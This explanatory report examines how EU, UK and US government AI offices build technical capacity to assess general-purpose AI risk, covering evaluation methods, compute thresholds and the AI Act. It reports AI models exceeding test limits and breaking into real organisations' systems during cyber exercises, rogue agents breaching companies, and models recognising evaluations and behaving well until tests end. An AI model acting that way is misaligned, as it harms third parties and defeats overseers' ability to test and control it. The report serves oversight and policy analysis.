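# Technical capacity in government AI offices: recruiting specialists to assess general-purpose AI risk

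## General-purpose AI and the public bodies that oversee it

General-purpose AI models are large computer models that can do many different tasks, such as writing, programming, translating and making images. A few companies develop the most capable ones. Other companies build general-purpose models into their own products. Since 2023, several governments have set up offices to examine these models, and the offices are hiring computer scientists, engineers and other specialists to check what the developers report. These offices include the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, now known as CAISI.

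### The models

A generative model produces new text, code, audio, images or video, usually in response to a written prompt. Most people first encountered generative AI through ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators, who were midway through drafting a law on AI.

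The *General-purpose AI models* page of Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts a specialised model that finds faulty components on a production line with a general-purpose model, which learns from very large amounts of data with no single task in view. The EU defined the term in 2024 in Article 3(63) of the AI Act, its general law on AI. Under that definition, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be fit for use in a variety of downstream systems, meaning the products that others build on top of it. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before any release.

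*Recital 99* of the EU AI Act (recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law) gives large generative models as the typical example of general-purpose AI, so in practice the terms "generative" and "general-purpose" overlap heavily. But a model that only composes piano music is generative without being general-purpose. Generality is also hard to measure. As a rough guide, the European Commission suggests in its questions and answers on the subject that a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and has learned from a large amount of data.

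A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term is relative, so a model can drop out of the category within months without changing. The closest category in the AI Act is the general-purpose model "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Companies that provide these models have extra duties under the Act.

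Training begins with a very large collection of text and other data, and a model whose parameters hold no useful pattern. A program shows the model part of a passage, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers call this self-supervision because the data already contain the right answers, so nobody has to label them. Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work, a stage called post-training. One common technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the parameters shift towards whatever scored well. Developers increasingly look to post-training for new gains in ability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's international scientific report on AI safety.

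Developers do not specify in advance what a general-purpose model will be able to do. They find out by testing it, much as an outsider would, but with far better access. According to the international report, models could excel in complex settings and still fail at counting objects. A high score on one task is therefore poor evidence of how a model will perform on another, which is a large part of why overseeing these models requires specialists.

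The AI Act uses "provider" for the company or body that develops a model and places it on the market. *Recital 97*, a part of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists several ways to release a model, of which the two most important are the application programming interface (API) and the direct download. With an API, the model stays on the provider's computers and other companies' software sends it requests, so the provider can watch for misuse, correct a fault or withdraw the model. A direct download gives the customer the model's parameters, often called weights. Nobody can then recall the copies, and the customer can run the model anywhere or train it further into a new one.

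One general-purpose model ends up inside many products. A bank's help desk, a hospital's note-taking tool and a programmer's assistant may all run on the same model under different names. If someone finds a prompt that makes the model ignore its safety training, that prompt will probably work, with small changes, in all three. The bank and the hospital may not know that they share this weakness, and they are poorly placed to fix it because they did not train the model. This is a practical reason to supervise the model at its source as well as the individual products.

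### Four kinds of harm

The same four risk areas recur in official documents: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's recruitment notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists them as fields in which the Office wants expertise.

The main worry about CBRN harm is that a model could help someone with bad intentions and little training, for example by supplying the missing steps for making a nerve agent and correcting their mistakes. Much of the chemistry has legitimate uses, so a tester has to know which answers would really help a poisoner and which are in any textbook. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that should help government agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. It was Scale's first benchmark under a partnership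 with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Cyber offence means breaking into computer systems or damaging them. A model might find an unknown flaw in a hospital's network software and write code that exploits it to give an attacker access.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop or correct it, even if no attacker is involved. This was once a mostly theoretical concern. But *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had breached companies weeks before the White House finalised a voluntary framework, in August 2026, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. Those breaches belong under cyber offence as much as under loss of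 control, because the agents acted outside their limits and could do damage only because they were good at hacking.

Harmful manipulation is the least tangible of the four. For example, the operator of a chatbot that millions of people consult every day could quietly tune its answers to turn users against a vaccine or a candidate, without any single answer being false. The harm lies in what people come to believe, and testers have to distinguish it from ordinary persuasion. That takes psychologists and social scientists at least as much as programmers.

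The official lists do not match exactly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights as well as these four, and the US centre's list is shorter.

### A regulator, a research institute and a testing centre

The AI Office is the only one of the three bodies that can compel a company to do anything. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) records that the Commission, the EU's executive, created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, months before the AI Act came into force. It is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, rather than a separate agency, and it grew out of an existing AI unit there; Kroet (2024) reported in May of that year that Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, would lead it.

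The Office is the sole supervisor of general-purpose model providers across the EU. A company that builds a product on someone else's model will usually answer to a national authority instead. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to enforce the rules on model providers by requesting information, evaluating models, ordering corrective action and imposing fines. It mainly publishes guidance on the rules: a code of practice for general-purpose models, guidelines for their providers, and a template for the training-data summary that every provider must make public.

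AISI has no such powers. The British government launched it at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in 2023, and it developed out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. UK AISI's *Careers* describes it as a research institution within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry, as the AI Office is part of the Commission. It cannot demand a model from anyone, but companies voluntarily give it access to several frontier models before their release.

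AISI produces research, including its Frontier AI Trends Report, rather than issuing rulings. It also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. AISI's influence depends on whether companies and ministers find its work worth heeding, so it would have very little to offer them if its technical reputation were poor.

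CAISSI works by agreement and sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directed federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre's own pages use "SI" to mean AI. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) reports that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still write "AI".

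NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mandate as serving as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and making voluntary agreements with developers. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among the examples, and manipulation is included only as foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. A body tends to hire for the risks in its mandate, so this difference from the European list affects staffing.

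The centre signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can see what the models are capable of. The centre cannot require this access, and a company that stopped cooperating would break no law on testing. The centre also had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

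CAISSI still publishes work on evaluation methods and Chinese models, although the administration has reportedly restricted what it can release. Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) said in June that the centre had reportedly been told to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. In late November the centre also released draft guidance for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. An Associated Press story from November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), was therefore too sweeping in saying that the centre "has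 stopped publishing its research". The White House has been less open about its own testing framework, which it had not released by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Inside the AI Office

The AI Office has six units, all listed in the European Commission's *European AI Office*, and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. Four of the units mainly promote or coordinate the use of AI: Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. The AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit do most of the enforcement, so only part of the Office examines models.

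The AI Safety unit (CNECT A.3) identifies the systemic risks of very capable models, looks at possible ways to reduce them, and handles evaluation and testing. The founding announcement, *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, gave the unit these tasks. *European Union, AI Office*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the unit's aim as preventing large-scale risks from the most advanced models and systems. The Regulation and Compliance unit (A.2) works with the member states to apply the Act uniformly and contributes to investigations and sanctions.

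Lawyers and technology specialists, the Office's title for its scientific and engineering staff, work together in case teams. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a vacancy notice for a legal officer in A.2, includes investigating possible infringements with colleagues from other disciplines, and the recruitment notice for technology specialists includes the same task. Suppose a provider reports that its new model gives no useful help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon. A specialist has to judge whether the provider's tests were hard enough to support that claim, and run better ones if they were not. A lawyer has to decide whether any shortfall breaches the Act and build a case. That case depends on the specialist having read the tests correctly, and it has to survive a challenge from a company with excellent lawyers and engineers of its own.

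AISI and CAISSI do not bring infringement cases, but their staff also have to judge models that the developers know far better. Any such body has to work out what it needs to know and which specialists to employ.

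## What technical capacity is and why regulators want their own

Technical capacity is a public body's ability to reach and defend its own judgement on a technical claim about a model. A typical claim is that a model gives no useful help to someone trying to make a nerve agent. An office with technical capacity can work out whether the claim is true, say how sure it is, and defend its answer when the provider's engineers dispute it. That defence requires usable records of the tests, and a tester who gets the right answer without keeping them will probably lose the argument.

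### The five parts

The most obvious part of technical capacity is people who have trained, tested or attacked models themselves. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, argued in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that designing rules on computing thresholds or audits takes people who understand "the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment". Testing the models requires at least as much expertise.

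These people need access to the models, and the level of access varies. Through an ordinary public API, a tester sees only the model's answers and cannot tell whether a model that refuses a request could have helped. Testing a version without safeguards settles this. Visible reasoning, the text a model writes for itself while working on a problem, gives clues to why it did something. The developer's records show how the model behaved in training and in daily use. METR, a non-profit organisation that studies the most advanced AI agents, had ten business days of API access with visible reasoning when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Even so, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

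Computing power determines how many times staff can run a test. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in one attempt out of twenty on average. An office that can pay for only one attempt will most likely report that the model cannot do the task. With twenty attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success rises to 64%.

A real case shows the same effect, and why an office needs secure test facilities. In 2026 AISI ran an exercise 43 times in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the runs the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations. A single run would have had about a four in five chance of missing this behaviour. The model could reach real people only because AISI had deliberately left the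 internet connection on, which was its standard practice in cyber tests at the time. AISI has since changed that practice.

Private testers have made a similar mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests built by an evaluation partner. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

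The last part is a set of procedures for turning findings into decisions. If a tester finds that a model has corrected a flawed recipe for a toxin, someone must repeat the test, decide who may see the transcript, and give the result to an official who can act on it. The office also needs to decide beforehand how strong a result must be to justify action. Without these procedures, the provider may release the model before anyone acts on the finding.

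A shortage in one part of technical capacity limits what the others can achieve. Without early access to models, even good researchers can only study those already in use. Early access is also of little use unless the office has people to design the tests.

### Earlier definitions

*Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022), a study the UK government's Office for AI commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, examined whether British regulators saw a need for "common capacity". The term meant mechanisms and structures for coordination, knowledge sharing and resource pooling. Regulators would hold this capacity jointly; for example, a hospital inspectorate and a financial supervisor might share one team of data scientists. That would help small regulators, but the definition doesn't specify what the shared team must be able to do.

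*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer match. It defines oversight capacity as the ability to achieve oversight, which requires both understanding (sufficient expertise, for example) and resources for exercising control, such as human labour and monitoring tools. The paper is about the automation of AI research, but its definition applies fairly well to regulators. It distinguishes capacity from the oversight actually done, since an organisation can employ experts and still skip the checks, through negligence or to save money. It also defines an "oversight gap" as the amount of oversight needed minus the amount achieved. This gap can widen while an office is growing, if the work it has to check grows faster.

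Technical capacity is narrower than oversight capacity in this sense. It covers judging a claim, and leaves control over the company to the law.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives a reason why the ability to judge matters especially for frontier models. Some American courts use a statistical tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The main obstacle to checking COMPAS is trade secrecy, so forced disclosure would let anyone with statistical training assess it. Recent frontier models can detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this. He rated six oversight arrangements on his own and offers the resulting pattern as a hypothesis, but the contrast between COMPAS and frontier models seems right.

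### What people confuse with capacity

Legal power is the right to demand a model, order changes to it or impose a fine. Policy groups usually distinguish this from capacity. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *New rules?* (2024) called for independent institutions with both "the required resources and statutory backing", and the Tony Blair Institute listed more funding, AI expertise and powers as separate needs for British regulators.

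Total headcount is a poor measure of technical capacity. According to Transformer, AISI said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. A regulator could double in size by hiring lawyers and press officers and be no better at assessing a model. Advice from outside experts can inform an office's judgement, but an office that can only repeat that advice has not reached a judgement of its own.

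Governments also run many programmes to teach civil servants to use AI. In a summary of the Turing study, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin distinguishes "regulation of AI" from "AI for regulation", which means using AI to make a regulator's work more effective. Learning to draft letters with a chatbot is useful, but it will not help an official much in deciding whether that chatbot is safe.

### Two invented offices

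Northland and Southland are two hypothetical countries. Northland's AI office has the legal power to demand any model or document from any provider, but it employs forty lawyers and nobody who has ever trained a model. Southland's institute employs forty researchers and owns a large computing cluster, but no company is required to deal with it.

A provider sends Northland a new model with 900 pages of test results. Northland's lawyers can check that the papers arrived on time and that no required chapter is missing. They also have the power to order better tests, but Northland has almost no technical capacity, so they cannot tell whether the original tests were hard enough or which others the company should run.

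Southland borrows the same model, and within two weeks its researchers find that the safeguards fail. They can tell the company, the government and the public. If the company resents this, it can refuse to share its next model.

Southland is the harder case for the definition, because access to models is part of capacity and Southland has access only for as long as companies allow it. Even so, it is better to count access as part of capacity however an office gets it, and to treat a legal right as one way of securing access rather than as part of the definition. The two countries have different problems that need different remedies. A statute would secure Southland's access, but Northland already has a statute, and its lawyers would still lack the skill to design a test if it passed another.

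The AI Office and AISI only loosely resemble Northland and Southland. The AI Office has hired specialists, and AISI has received several frontier models before release.

### The argument for specialists on staff

The case for in-house specialists has four premises:

1. Legal duties on providers turn on technical facts.
2. The provider holds most of the evidence about those facts and gains from a favourable reading of it.
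3. A reader without research experience cannot reliably tell a sound safety claim from a weak one.
4. Outside experts cannot fully replace staff, because someone has to choose the questions, judge the answers and answer for the decision.

If all four claims are true, a regulator that intends to enforce such duties needs its own specialists. Each claim faces a serious objection.

### Do the duties have to turn on technical facts?

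Officials can check whether a provider filed a document on time without technical help. But the AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Officials need technical help to check whether providers have done this, because the answer depends on what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

Well-informed people can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the catastrophic risks from the company's own models. METR then reviewed the part on models that automate AI research, with access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy.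 A threshold in a statute would raise the same difficulty.

One could object that instead of imposing such duties, the law should make companies pay for whatever harm their models cause. Companies would then hire the testers and weigh the evidence themselves, with far better information than any ministry has. This is probably right for many harms. If a bank's chatbot misleads customers about fees, for example, the customers can show what they lost, and the bank can pay them and pursue the model's provider for its share.

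Liability works much less well for disasters. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing €500 billion of damage, and a precaution that costs €100 million would remove the risk. The expected damage is €500 million, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But a company with assets of €50 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only €50 million, and on purely financial grounds it will skip the precaution. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but the insurer would then need specialists to assess the risk.

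A court that hears the claim must also decide whether the company took reasonable care, which is much the same technical question, and by then the damage has happened. So liability can reduce the number of risks a regulator has to check in advance, but it does not help much with the large-scale risks that the AI Office, AISI and the US centre mainly look at.

### Who holds the evidence

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. According to the report, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the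 redacted material, which had several plausible explanations.

This kind of ambiguity is probably a bigger problem than lying. A company with investors and a launch date can choose the more favorable of two defensible interpretations without deceiving anyone.

Companies do sometimes report things that reflect badly on them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Both disclosures appear in a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But a regulator cannot rely on every provider to be this candid, or to remain candid when the stakes are higher.

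The cheaper alternative to a team of specialists is to fine companies heavily for false information and to protect employees who report it. An engineer inside the company knows more about its systems than a government tester ever will, and getting a truthful report from that engineer costs much less than running a laboratory.

Both measures are worth having, but they work better when the regulator has technical staff. A fine deters a company only in proportion to the chance that the regulator will notice the falsehood. If a provider expects to pay €10 million one time in a hundred, the expected cost is only €100,000. Tip-offs also need a reader who understands them. Suppose an employee writes that the team "barely elicited" the model before its biology tests. An official has to know that elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, time and repeated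 attempts, and that a low score without it means very little.

Whistleblowers also can't report what nobody inside has noticed. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins by Claude models in July 2026, when it searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts. It later explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering files to share with METR. That set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. The fourth incident might have gone unnoticed if staff had not been preparing files for an outsider. METR is a non-profit, so the episode supports outside scrutiny in general more than government staff in particular.

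### How to read a safety claim

METR's review of another part of the same Anthropic report shows what research experience adds. In that part, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions.

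Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Someone who compared only the two conclusions would have seen agreement and looked no further. The difference matters because a risk can be low for different reasons. This kind of catastrophe happens only if a model is misaligned, it is capable of doing the damage, and the safeguards fail. The overall risk is the product of those three chances. The numbers and both readers in the table below are invented.

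| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is seriously misaligned | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the safeguards would fail | 10% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Overall risk once a later model is certainly able to do it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

Both readers would say today that the risk is low. Reader A could keep saying roughly that for a while, but Reader B's reassurance stops holding as models improve. METR's position is closer to Reader B's.

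METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from two much weaker models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited. By June 2026, such limits were harder to confirm. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

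The reader also has to know how much reassurance a clean test result provides, which depends on how often the test catches misaligned models. Suppose you think a model has a 20% chance of being seriously misaligned, and it then passes a test that never flags a sound model. The chance falls to about 2% if the test catches nine out of ten misaligned models, but only to about 15% if it catches three out of ten.

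A test is less likely to detect bad behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves well until the test ends. METR (2026) raised this in March as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic had not caught in its assessment. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In August, Anthropic acknowledged as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

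Anthropic rated it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered. It supported this with four claims, drawn from its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it had trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Each claim supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could support a stronger conclusion if they are independent of each other, but they add up to much less if a model could defeat most of them at once with a single undetected ability, such as skill at hiding its aims.

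METR needed access as well as skill. It saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled researcher who saw only the public version would have been too reassured.

Readers can spot some flaws without a research background. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about an earlier report from February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The finding about what the model could do rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Any civil servant who has run a public consultation would ask how the company chose those 16 people and what they stood to gain. Readers do need a research background to spot gaps between a test and the claim it supposedly supports, which are easy to miss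 because every sentence in the report can be accurate.

A good checklist might do the same work as specialist staff. Aviation and medicine rely heavily on standards and checklists, which often help ordinary staff catch errors that experts miss. Staff reviewing a model report could use a checklist to check whether the developer tested a version without safeguards, how many attempts the model had at each task, and whether anyone looked for signs of evaluation awareness. That would catch omissions with little effort and make reports from different companies easier to compare.

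But Anthropic's report would probably have done well on such a checklist. It contained an alignment assessment, an account of its monitoring and a section on limitations. METR's complaint was about how much this material proved. A checklist can record that a test took place, but somebody still has to think about the particular model and test to judge whether the result could have been different. Developers would also learn to write for the checklist. And because the tests change with every generation of models, an office that relied on a checklist would need specialists to keep rewriting it.

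### Why not hire the expertise when needed?

Much of the relevant knowledge is outside government, in universities, specialist firms and non-profits such as METR. An office could buy it case by case, but someone in the office would still have to decide what to buy. Contractors can't answer a question as broad as "Is this model safe?" They need a specific one, such as whether biology students using the model fix a faulty laboratory procedure more often than students using a search engine, and it takes a good deal of expertise to think of that question.

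Someone also has to judge the results, especially when two experts disagree, and then explain the decision to a court or a parliament. An outside evaluator may depend on the company's goodwill. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, in part because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

The most difficult objection to hiring permanent staff is that expertise in this field goes out of date very fast. A researcher who leaves a leading company for a ministry immediately loses access to the company's unpublished methods. Tests become outdated just as quickly. METR's hardest tasks could not measure the limits of Mythos 5, and by August Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the results to be very informative. On this view, permanent staff are a poor investment,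 and a government should temporarily hire people who have just been working on the newest models.

This objection is largely right, but it applies mainly to knowledge of particular models, tools and tests. The habit of asking whether a test could have detected the problem stays useful much longer. METR's doubts about evaluation awareness in March applied just as well to the stronger models of August. Specialists who test new models every month will also fall behind much more slowly than those who only read companies' reports, so the objection is partly an argument for giving government staff early access and enough computing power. Hiring consultants does not avoid the problem either, because an office with no up-to-date staff will struggle to tell which bidders are up to date.

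In-house specialists will still make mistakes. AISI, which has some of the most experienced testers in any government, left the internet connection on. On 4 August 2026 it published its own report on what had happened, and members of Parliament can question the minister responsible for AISI.

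## What the EU's AI Act requires technical staff to do

The AI Act contains very little about the AI Office's specialists. Their work follows from the duties the Act places on providers and the powers it gives the Commission to enforce them. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, kept the main duties on model providers and gave the Office more products to supervise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text.

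### Which models carry systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross this threshold, so the notice can be due before training ends.

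Engineers usually estimate training computation with the approximation C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. For each token, the program performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore takes

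6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is 20% over the threshold.

To check a provider's figure, staff need to know how many parameters the model uses for each token, since many large models use only some of them. If this one used 40 billion of its 200 billion at a time, training would take about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Staff also need to know how many times the provider went through the data, because a second pass over the same 10 trillion tokens doubles the total. The Act counts "cumulative" computation, so a provider that used 9 × 10^24 operations for initial training and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning has exceeded the threshold, even if its technical paper gives only the first number.

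Staff can make a second estimate from the hardware. Suppose the provider ran 10,000 chips for 35 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Chips run below this peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of peak speed, the run used about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but at 30% it used about 9 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. A provider that wants to stay out of the category has a motive to assume the lower speed, so a specialist would ask for the training logs, which show how many tokens the system processed per second. If the two estimates are far apart, the provider may have left out a later stage of training.

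Outsiders can't do this check well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the company's training computation had typically been too high. This is a provider's own claim, and confirming it would require the logs. Article 53(5) lets the Commission prescribe how providers measure and calculate figures in their documentation, to make them "comparable and verifiable". Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several civil-society groups have asked EU leaders to go further and build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. In their open letter, the groups complain that the most demanding duties now depend on what providers declare about themselves.

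Even an accurate count of training operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If training methods became another ten times as efficient, models of the same ability would fall below the EU's threshold. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary and lets it designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A provider whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. In all these cases, staff have to judge models' abilities directly.

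Warnings can also come from outside the Office. Article 90 lets the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the Office, send it a "qualified alert" about a model. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must include the reasons for it and the relevant facts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Office's staff then have to check whether the panel is right, for example by repeating the experiment behind the alert. The European Commission announced that the Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. If such a company reports a dangerous fault, someone has to work out whether it lies in the model or in the company's own software.

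### What providers have to show

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for providers whose models carry systemic risk. The Office's staff need to check whether providers meet each duty.

| Provider's duty | What a specialist has to find out |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test results (Article 53) | Whether the tests could have produced the reported scores, and whether the document describes the model now on sale |
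| Information for companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Whether their engineers could learn the model's limits from it |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Whether the provider's data-collection software recognises and obeys opt-outs |
| Public summary of training data (Article 53) | Whether the summary is consistent with the provider's data records |
| State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing (Article 55) | Whether the testers got the model's best performance and tried hard to defeat its safeguards |
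| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks (Article 55) | Whether the safeguards reduce the risk by as much as the provider claims |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 55) | What the model did, why, and whether the fix would prevent a repeat |
| Cybersecurity (Article 55) | Whether an intruder, an employee or the model itself could copy the weights |

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. For models put on the market before 2 August 2025, providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Companies constantly retrain and update models, so staff may have to decide whether a product is still the old model or a new one under the same name.

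The AI Act's phrase "state of the art" creates the most work for technical staff because tests go out of date quickly. The AI Office therefore needs people who know which methods good testers currently use.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk and requires three main kinds of document. A Safety and Security Framework sets out how the provider assesses and limits risks across its models. A Model Report applies the framework to a particular model, and the provider should normally give it to the Office by the time the model goes on the market. The provider must also report serious incidents, and its first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days.

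A specialist reviewing the framework would look first at the risk tiers, which the Code requires providers to define in measurable terms. A tier such as "the model significantly assists attackers" is not usable until someone decides what counts as significant and which test would show it. The specialist would then check what the company has committed to do when a model reaches the tier, and whether the company could do so in time.

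The Model Report must explain why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions it would no longer be acceptable. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. These are worth reading closely because they show what the model did, not only how the provider scored it. But if one run in ten has a fault, a random sample of five will include no faulty runs 59% of the time.

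The chapter also covers the company's internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold these four responsibilities must have adequate resources, including computing power. A technical specialist can help check this by asking whether the person responsible for assurance could get enough computing time to repeat a test, even if the product team did not want it repeated.

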